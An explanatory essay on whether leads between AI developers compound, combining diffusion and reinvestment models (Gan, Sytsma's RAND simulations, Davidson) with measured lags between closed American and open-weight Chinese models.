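The wind in the car example pushes both labs equally. Knowledge can also pass from the leader to the follower, and a follower that is further behind has more to copy. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, describes the follower's monthly progress as

own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The first term grows as the follower adds chips and as its AI gets better at research. The second term is diffusion, the spread of the leader's knowledge to others, which closes a share δ of the gap each month. If the follower overtakes the leader, this term drops to zero.

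Suppose the leader halts when the follower is six months behind, and the follower has been getting 80 percent of its progress from the leader's knowledge. If its own research continues at a constant speed, it closes 69 percent of the gap in the first six months. By then there is much less left to copy, so the remaining 31 percent takes another six months. In general, the time the follower needs is its original lag multiplied by

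(1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

where u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader halts. If diffusion supplies half of the follower's progress, catching up takes 8.3 months. If it supplies none, catching up takes six.

Gan's full model, in which research speeds up as AI improves, also has a follower that is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. Both numbers are assumptions based on the AI Futures Project's judgments, and Gan chose the model's parameters to fit them. The fit implies that the follower closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month and initially gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader. It also implies that, without the leader's help, a follower with the same AI would do research at only 13 percent of the leader's speed, which the leader could reach with 1.7 percent of its computing power.

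Even with no diffusion, a follower with as much computing power as the leader would reach the leader's current level in 4.4 months. That is less than the six months it is behind, because the leader made the same progress earlier, with fewer chips.

For the same reason, a time lead can shrink while the capability gap stays the same. Suppose both sides stop their research for two years but keep adding chips. Neither has gained any ground, yet a follower that then resumed its research in secret would catch up in 5.7 months instead of 12. (Gan's main concern is international agreements to pause AI, and this is why they get harder to keep up over time.)

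### Whether leaks speed up too

If the leader keeps going, diffusion limits how far it can get ahead. With constant speeds, the capability gap settles where the leader adds to it as fast as the follower closes it:

gap = (leader's speed − speed of follower's own research) / δ

The time lead is this gap divided by the leader's speed. It can't settle above 1/δ, however fast the leader moves. With Gan's δ of 10.6 percent a month, the limit is about nine months.

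If research at both labs speeds up tenfold and knowledge still leaks at the same rate δ, the time lead settles at the same number of months as before, but the capability lead becomes ten times as large. If δ also rises tenfold, the time lead settles at a tenth of its old length, and the capability lead doesn't grow.

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that copying mostly won't speed up along with research, because leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, which will change much less than the research does, but admitted that AI might make spying easier or harder. In Mansfield's survey, cited earlier, firms said that rivals usually knew in detail how a new product worked within about a year. If that lag stayed the same while AI capability grew a hundredfold annually, the leader would have an enormous advantage. But some ideas spread through digital channels, and AI agents that can read every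 new paper and test its ideas the same day would speed up copying about as much as they speed up discovery.

### How being ahead can pay for staying ahead

In the simple version of Gan's model, being ahead doesn't make the leader any faster. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organization RAND, adds ways in which it could. Sytsma's model has two blocs of countries and follows three gaps between them: in the quality of their AI technology, in how widely they deploy it across the economy, and in the hardware they have to run it on. All three are capability leads, measured as ratios (strictly, as logarithms of ratios). Once the leader's initial head start is over, the gaps change each year as follows:

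- technology gap: λ₁ × technology gap + β × deployment gap
- deployment gap: ρ × technology gap + λ₂ × deployment gap
- hardware gap: μ × income gap + λ₃ × hardware gap

A negative λ means a gap fades on its own, for example because the follower copies the leader. The other terms link the gaps. Deploying AI widely provides experience and data that improve it (β), better AI is easier to deploy (ρ), and a richer bloc buys more hardware (μ). If deployment grows beyond what the hardware can support, a further term holds deployment back, and the bloc learns only from the AI it can run.

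A technology gap feeds itself if λ₁ is positive, which is how Sytsma represents AI that improves AI. But the leader can also pull away when λ₁ is negative. As long as hardware is plentiful and capital moves quickly, the gaps grow if

βρ > λ₁λ₂

Suppose both gaps would fade by 20 percent a year if left alone, so the right side is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the left side is 0.01 and the lead shrinks. If they are both 0.9, the left side is 0.81, and a leader that starts 10 percent ahead in both technology and deployment is 21 percent ahead after one year, 47 percent ahead after two, and more than twice as far along as the follower after three. This can happen without AI doing any research, because the leader's customers provide the experience that improves its products.

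In practice the leader would soon run short of hardware. Its lead can still grow if it spends enough of its extra income on chips and data centers. The condition then becomes

βμ > λ₁(λ₃ + μ)

If the technology and hardware gaps both fade at 20 percent a year, μ is 0.1 and β is 0.9, then the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.02, so the lead grows. A shortage of chips helps the leader here because the follower can't afford as many, whereas it would normally slow the leader and give the follower time to catch up. But 0.1 is the highest value of μ in Sytsma's main set of simulations, and it corresponds to putting about a tenth of the economy into AI infrastructure each year.

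### What the RAND simulations show

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with parameters drawn at random from wide ranges. In about a fifth of the runs, the two blocs converged. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. If the blocs start with equal incomes, the leader's must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's to reach that ratio. The table shows what drove these extreme cases.

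| Main driver of the hundredfold income gap | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI technology that improves itself | 1,942 | 96% |
| Income reinvested in hardware | 80 | 4% |
| Deployment and learning alone | 2 | Under 1% |

These shares depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose. The draws for λ₁ ran from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five in eight runs had a positive λ₁, which builds in the assumption that a technology gap reinforces itself. Roughly 78 percent of those runs ended in a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the others. Someone who thought a positive λ₁ unlikely would draw fewer positive values, and far fewer runs would end in a hundredfold gap.

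The top of that range is also doubtful. To get it, Sytsma assumed that automated research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress counts toward the quality of a bloc's technology, and that a quarter of the leader's advantage survives diffusion. These assumptions give a difference in growth rates of about 0.5 a year. But λ₁ is the rate at which the gap grows relative to its current size, and it equals the difference in growth rates only when the leader is 2.7 times ahead. For a smaller lead, the same λ₁ gives a smaller difference in growth.

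The follower typically has less time when the lead comes from self-improving AI. In a shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives a median time to a hundredfold gap of about 10 years with self-improving AI and about 14.5 years without it. Some runs with self-improving AI took only three years.

Self-improving AI also makes it harder for the follower to limit the leader's advantage. Sytsma tested a package of measures that slow the leader's research and hardware purchases, beginning when the leader's income is five times the follower's. The strongest version prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of cases without self-improving AI, but only 12 percent of cases with it. Weak measures taken early tended to work better than strong measures taken late.

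The model has no third countries or alliances, and its rates never change. Sytsma points out that if the follower's catch-up effect got stronger as the gap widened, the gap would stop growing at a very large size. The gap is also one of income between economies, so it could widen even while both blocs had equally good AI models, if one bloc used them far more.

### Growth that keeps speeding up

A lead in income can also grow when both economies follow the same path, as long as growth keeps accelerating. Tom Davidson works through this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). When economies grow at the same steady percentage, their relative sizes stay the same. But if AI can do all the work, a larger economy can build more AI and robots, which produce still more output. Davidson describes this with the equation

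Y = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the economy's starting size, t is time and k sets the pace. Let two economies start at 60 and 40, and choose k so that the larger one doubles in ten years.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio | Time lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 1.5 | 10 years |
| 10 | 120 | 60 | 2 | 10 years |
| 15 | 240 | 80 | 3 | 10 years |
| 19 | 1,200 | 109 | 11 | 10 years |

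The larger economy ends up with more than 90 percent of total output, but it never gets more than ten years ahead. The equation also gives it infinite output in year 20, so growth has to slow at some point. Davidson expects a leader to eventually reach the limits of technology and the others to then catch up, which would take about ten years in this example.

The time lead measures how long the leader stays dominant, and the ratio measures how strong the leader is in the meantime. A temporary advantage becomes permanent if the leader uses it to take something that the follower can't get later. Davidson's main example is energy and materials in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth.

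Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the others. Countries that trade grow more like a single economy, so a leader needs more than half of the world's output to outgrow the rest of the world combined. The United States produces about a quarter. Davidson thinks AI could raise its share to about 70 percent if it helped the country as much as the Industrial Revolution helped Britain. No country can make everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be expensive at first, though a country whose output soon doubled every year might accept the expense.

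Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. American AI companies would earn most by selling their services to factories around the world, and much of the new machinery would then be built abroad. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales its own companies wanted. Davidson tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading.

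A single company would be better at keeping secrets, but it owns very little of the world's physical capital. Suppose it acquired $1 trillion of factories and machines, and the rest of the world had $400 trillion. To overtake everyone else in nine months, before a rival matched its AI, it would have to double its physical capital every month. Davidson considers this unlikely but possible, and became somewhat more open to it after first publishing the essay.

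### Secrecy, theft and copying

In all these models a leader does better if less of its knowledge gets out. Secrecy helps more if the leader keeps going than if it halts. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the follower's catch-up time after the leader halts from 12 months to 14.9. The gain is small because diffusion has mostly faded by the time the follower has nearly caught up. If the leader keeps going, in the constant-speed version, halving δ raises the longest time lead that can last from about nine months to about 19.

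Secrecy is hard to maintain, though. Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology in the country, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled it out. Kokotajlo replies that a whole economy leaks far more than a single AI project, and that a project might have to keep its secrets for only a few years.

Theft can erase a lead of several years at once, which Gan's smooth rate of diffusion doesn't capture. A follower that steals a finished model and has enough chips to run it is level with the leader on the day of the theft. It doesn't automatically get the staff, data or half-finished experiments that would lead to the next model. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, but tested its own bomb four years after the United States did.

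A follower may be able to catch up without stealing anything, by using what the leader sells or publishes. Parker Whitfill imagines OpenAI using GPT-6 to build GPT-7, and GPT-7 to build GPT-8. A rival then uses GPT-8 to build GPT-9 and takes the lead, having spent far less on research. Whitfill asks how OpenAI could stop this, legally or technically. Rivals can also pay to use the leader's models and train their own on the answers. Davidson thinks OpenAI made its o1 reasoning model much easier to reproduce just by publishing a graph of how its performance improved with more computing power at the time of use.

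The obvious reply to Whitfill is that the leader can use its best model internally and sell a weaker one. The rival in the example would then get GPT-7 while OpenAI was already using GPT-8 for research. This protects the lead only while the unreleased model is much better at research than the one on sale, and the leader has to accept competitors' products looking as good as its own.

### Revenue, chips and harder problems

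Keeping the best model off the market also forgoes revenue needed for Sytsma's reinvestment loop. The more a leader sells, the more chips it can buy and the more it learns from use, but the more its rivals can copy. Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that investors would support a leading project for about five years without much revenue, as Google's parent company was then doing for DeepMind. But investors can pay for a follower's chips too, so their patience gives the leader an advantage only if they prefer to back whoever is ahead, which Kokotajlo's review suggests they might.

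Chips are harder to copy than ideas. Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in the matter, calls computing power the most important ingredient for developing leading AI models and urges America and its allies not to make it easier for China to catch up. But many companies share a country's chips, so a national advantage can mislead. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that the computing power in a single project is what counts. In its scenario, America has five times as much computing power as China but leads by only three to six months, because China pools its chips in one national effort. By Gan's formula, a follower with a fifth of the leader's computing power and no diffusion would need 8.7 months to make up a six-month lag after the leader halts.

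Reinvestment can also run into diminishing returns. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* argues that even where doubling the inputs to research more than doubles the output, the returns eventually start to fall more steeply. In the earlier example, the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 12 months, so a three-month lead makes the leader about 1.2 times as efficient as a follower on the same path. During the tenth doubling, the same lead makes the leader only 1.05 times as efficient if progress has slowed and the doubling takes 42 months, but about 1.8 times as efficient if progress has sped up and it takes 3.4 months.

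Diminishing returns therefore shrink a capability lead even if the follower copies nothing. They don't shorten the time lead by themselves, and they may lengthen it, because a follower is less likely to discover the leader's secrets on its own when ideas are hard to find. A leader that can keep a few important ideas secret may then stay ahead for longer.

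## Measured gaps between AI developers

If a lead in AI research compounds, the gaps between AI developers should have grown as AI took over more of the research. Most groups that measure these gaps compare closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The best closed models are American and most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so these measurements also roughly compare the two countries.

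### How to calculate a lag

A follower's lag is the time since the leader first reached the follower's best score. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on April 20, 2026 and scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI, the first closed model to beat that score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on November 18, 2025. Moonshot was five months behind on the day it released Kimi K2.6, and the lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model.

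The capability lead can change more suddenly than the time lag. When Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro was 6.1 points ahead of it. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro and the lead jumped to 7.8 points, though the time lag had grown by only three days.

Because scores are uncertain, Epoch counts an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed model unless the closed model is better by a statistically significant margin. By that rule, open-weight models were an average of four months behind between January and May 2026. If Epoch had required the open-weight model to score strictly higher, the average would have been six months.

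### The estimates so far

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of 3.5 months since 2023 (90 percent confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3), with an average capability gap of 7 points. At times there was no gap. In the summer of 2024, for example, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

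In May 2026, Epoch reported a time gap of four months and a capability gap of 8 points. Both are slight increases, well within the uncertainty of the earlier figures. Epoch had also changed its method, from averaging over score levels to averaging over days.

Government testers have found longer lags. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model released in April, and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months older. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June. CAISI (2026) judged it similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similar in cyber tasks to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

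Britain's AI Security Institute measured cyber skills such as finding and exploiting software flaws. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that leading open-weight models trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch has since published two more estimates, listed on its page *Open-weight models*: about 7 months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, and 6 to 7 months on its own cyber index.

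| Published | What the test measures | How far behind |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch's general index, since 2023 | 3.5 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch's general index, January to May | 4 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI's tests in five fields, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI's overall assessment, GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| July 2026 | AISI's cyber tests | 4–7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch's furniture-assembly test | 7 months |
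| October 2026 | Epoch's cyber index | 6–7 months |

Epoch's last two figures can't be compared with its first two because they come from narrower tests, so the apparent doubling of the lag in a year may not be real. In cyber, the only field here with estimates for both years, the lag seems to have shrunk since 2025, although AISI and Epoch use different tests.

The best evidence of a growing lag is a spring 2026 comparison across 17 benchmarks. It found open-weight models eight to ten months behind on private tests, whose questions are not publicly available, and four to six months behind on public ones. On both kinds of test, the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. But R1 came out unusually soon after OpenAI's first reasoning model, so measuring from that point would make almost any later lag look like growth.

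### The United States and China

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to an Epoch analysis reported in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. The lag ranged from four to 14 months, and every model that reached the top of Epoch's index in that time was American.

Estimates in percentages make the race look much closer. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, the Chinese state newspaper China Daily put it at about 3 percent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

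The newest estimate is a forecast that the gap may widen, so it doesn't conflict with a narrow gap in October. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned on November 27 that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind because of export controls on chips and a crackdown on copying from American models.

### Who is in first place

First place keeps changing hands among a few American companies. In Epoch's data, Google led in November 2025, OpenAI in December, Google again from February 19, 2026, and OpenAI again from March 5. Most of these changes involved a point or two, which is less than the uncertainty in the scores, so the companies were close to tied.

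The lead also changed hands in the autumn. On October 28, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, while only selected users had access to it. By November 17, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second. Google released Gemini 4 Neon the next day, and it came third.

The lead among the followers also changes. CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the best Chinese model in November 2025. DeepSeek V4 Pro held that position by the following April, and GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model when it came out in June. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts America's three leading companies with a changing group of dozens in China.

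Winning one round hasn't kept any company in first place for long, but the group of companies that can win has stayed small.

### Why the estimates disagree

Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or by training on similar questions. According to DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI's tests, some of which are private, put it eight months behind. CAISI committed to its tests in advance, so it did not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. The private tests may exaggerate the gap a little, because testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, whose versions can have faults.

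The choice of test can also change which developer appears to be ahead. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, beat the best American models at front-end coding, which covers the part of a website that users see. Axios based its headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) on results like that. The same month, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly below the newest leading models in cyber. Lambert's *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026) argues that an average over many tests can hide one on which a model does dramatically worse. Lambert expects open-weight models to stay closest in coding, where public data is plentiful and a computer can check the answers.

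Percentage gaps also tend to shrink as scores approach the maximum, which can be misleading. Suppose a leader scores 60 percent on a test and a follower scores 45, which is 25 percent lower. Later they score 97 and 94, a difference of only 3 percent, but the follower now makes twice as many mistakes as the leader. The leader's odds of solving a given task rose from 1.8 to 2.1 times the follower's, so by that measure the gap has widened.

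CAISI's scale avoids this because it is based on odds. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 460 points below GPT-5.5, which means that GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving.

The capability gap can also widen while the time lag shrinks, if the leader is improving faster than before. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz guesses that K3 was about six months behind and adds that "the months are denser now". METR estimated that Anthropic was recently improving its models about 1.9 times as fast as before. If the same speedup applied to cyber capabilities, a lag that fell from 8 months to 5.5 (the midpoints of AISI's two ranges) would now represent as much progress as 10.5 months at the old pace, so the capability gap would have grown by almost a third.

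Epoch's general index had not clearly shown such a widening by May, when the gap averaged 8 points, up from 7. Most of the models in METR's assessment are newer than May.

### Models that companies keep to themselves

All these lags are between models that outsiders can test. Epoch warns that its figures probably understate the true gap, because leading companies don't always release their best models. For example, its data include an unreleased mathematics system from Google DeepMind but no index score for it.

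I found no regular measurement of how far unreleased models are ahead of released ones, but a few cases give a rough idea. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations in April 2026 and released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public in June. That suggests a delay of about two months between a model's first outside use and general release, plus however long Anthropic had already used it internally. In the Navier–Stokes race, OpenAI used a model that had been in training for only a few days and was already well ahead of the one it sold.

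The real lag between the companies' best models is the public lag plus the leader's release delay, minus the follower's. Moonshot planned to publish K3's parameters within 11 days of announcing it. If an open-weight developer holds no model back for longer than that, a four-month public lag and a two-month delay at the leading company mean a real lag of about six months.

Release delays can also create a false trend. If leading companies start holding models back for longer, the lag between public models will shrink even if the followers are no closer. If the leaders then release several models at once, the lag will appear to grow.

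### What keeps followers close

Trailing AI developers are closer to the leaders than their resources would suggest. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as two leading Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai), combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how a developer with a tenth of a leader's computing power could keep up.

A trailing developer could overtake the leader only by finding better algorithms. A shortage of chips does push researchers to be efficient, but the richest companies can afford more experiments and pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does. Epoch therefore thinks the leaders are more likely to find the best new methods.

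Copying the leader's methods is easier, because staff change jobs and talk to each other, and companies publish some of their work. Knowing that something is possible can also help. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold2 within seven months, despite limited information about it. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several developers followed within months, some with several times less computing power.

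Even a developer that understood a new method at once would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. Methods and staff also move both to and from the leader. If a new idea makes two companies twice as efficient, the one with ten times the computing power keeps that tenfold advantage.

Training on the leader's outputs, which people in the industry loosely call distillation, helps the follower more than the leader. It doesn't take much text. About 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) are enough to pass on much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ability, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude.

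A follower gains less from distillation when its model is small. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5 percent on graduate-level science questions. After training on R1's answers, a model of almost the same working size scored 62.1 percent, and one about a twenty-fifth of that size scored 33.8 percent. Epoch guesses that distillation makes up for a several-fold shortage of computing power but not a tenfold one.

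If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year, a developer's effective resources grow ninefold a year. A follower with a tenth of the leader's resources would then be roughly 12.6 months behind. If distillation effectively tripled the follower's resources, the gap would shrink to about 6.6 months, within the range the testers found. The growth rates are assumptions, so the match may be a coincidence.

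Lambert suggests that the gap may also stay small because capability rises only with the logarithm of computing power, so each tenfold increase adds the same number of points. A follower that always had a tenth of the leader's computing power would then stay the same number of points behind, even as both used more.

### What could push them back

Some of these advantages are under threat. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* describes how the White House and the leading American developers have accused Chinese companies of using distillation without permission. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now coordinate their defenses, and both houses of Congress have been working on legislation. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) argues, however, that the industry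 widely accepts distillation.

Distillation may also be getting less useful. Developers increasingly train models by trial and error on practice tasks, and Lambert thinks a better teacher model helps less with this kind of training. Epoch agrees that followers will probably need their own practice tasks and the computing power to run them.

Chips are the larger constraint. Export controls officially keep the newest Nvidia chips out of China, and Chinese manufacturers can't make enough of their own. An Alibaba researcher quoted by Egypt Independent said American companies were putting "massive compute" into the next generation of research while Alibaba was stretched thin. The head of Zhipu has said the gap may be widening.

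Comparison with Meta gives some idea of how much these restrictions matter, because Meta is an American company and doesn't face the export controls. Its closed model Muse Spark came out on April 8, 2026, with a score that Anthropic and OpenAI had first passed on February 5. That put Meta two months behind, while the best open-weight models were at least five months behind by the same strict rule. This evidence is limited because it comes from one model and Meta differs from the Chinese companies in other ways.

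### Whether leads are compounding

If leads compounded, followers' lag in months, measured on the same private tests and by the same rule, would grow with each generation of models. It would grow most for followers whose own AI helped least with research. One of the leading companies would also start to win every round.

None of this has clearly happened. The cyber lag was shorter in mid-2026 than in 2025, and the lag on Epoch's general index barely changed. The comparison of 17 benchmarks showed a growing lag, but that result depends heavily on the starting point. Developers were still overtaking each other for first place in November 2026. Lambert had expected the leaders' much larger resources to widen their lead more obviously, but in February 2026 judged that a gap of about six months was "holding steady".

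The data count against time leads compounding quickly, such as a lag that doubles every six months, but could easily fail to show slower compounding. An increase in the lag from six months to seven over a year would be smaller than the difference between Epoch's two rules for what counts as catching up.

The data provide less evidence about capability leads. A lead in capability can grow even when the lead in time does not, as happens when two labs follow the same accelerating path a fixed time apart. To detect that growth, testers would need to publish the gap in points for each generation of models, on a test that the best models can't max out.

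If the lag grows in 2027, the cause will be hard to identify, because a shortage of chips, a crackdown on distillation and AI-assisted research at the leading companies would all affect the scores in much the same way. Comparing the Chinese companies with American followers like Meta would help, since those followers face fewer restrictions but also lack the leaders' best internal models.

Partial automation is also a weak test of what would happen if AI did all the research. Suppose the leader's AI works ten times as fast as the follower's, and their human researchers are equally fast. If AI does half the work and people do the rest, the leader finishes a project only 1.8 times as fast as the follower, because the human half takes both of them the same time. If AI does everything, the leader is ten times as fast.

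As in Whitfill's example, followers can also use the leader's AI in their own research. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each point on Epoch's index makes researchers about 9 percent more productive, so a model 8 points better would make them twice as productive. In April 2026 Epoch described the leaders' gains from using AI in their research as perhaps noticeable but not yet "game-changing", and expected that to change within a few years. A leader whose AI did all of its research would have a much stronger reason to stop renting that AI out.
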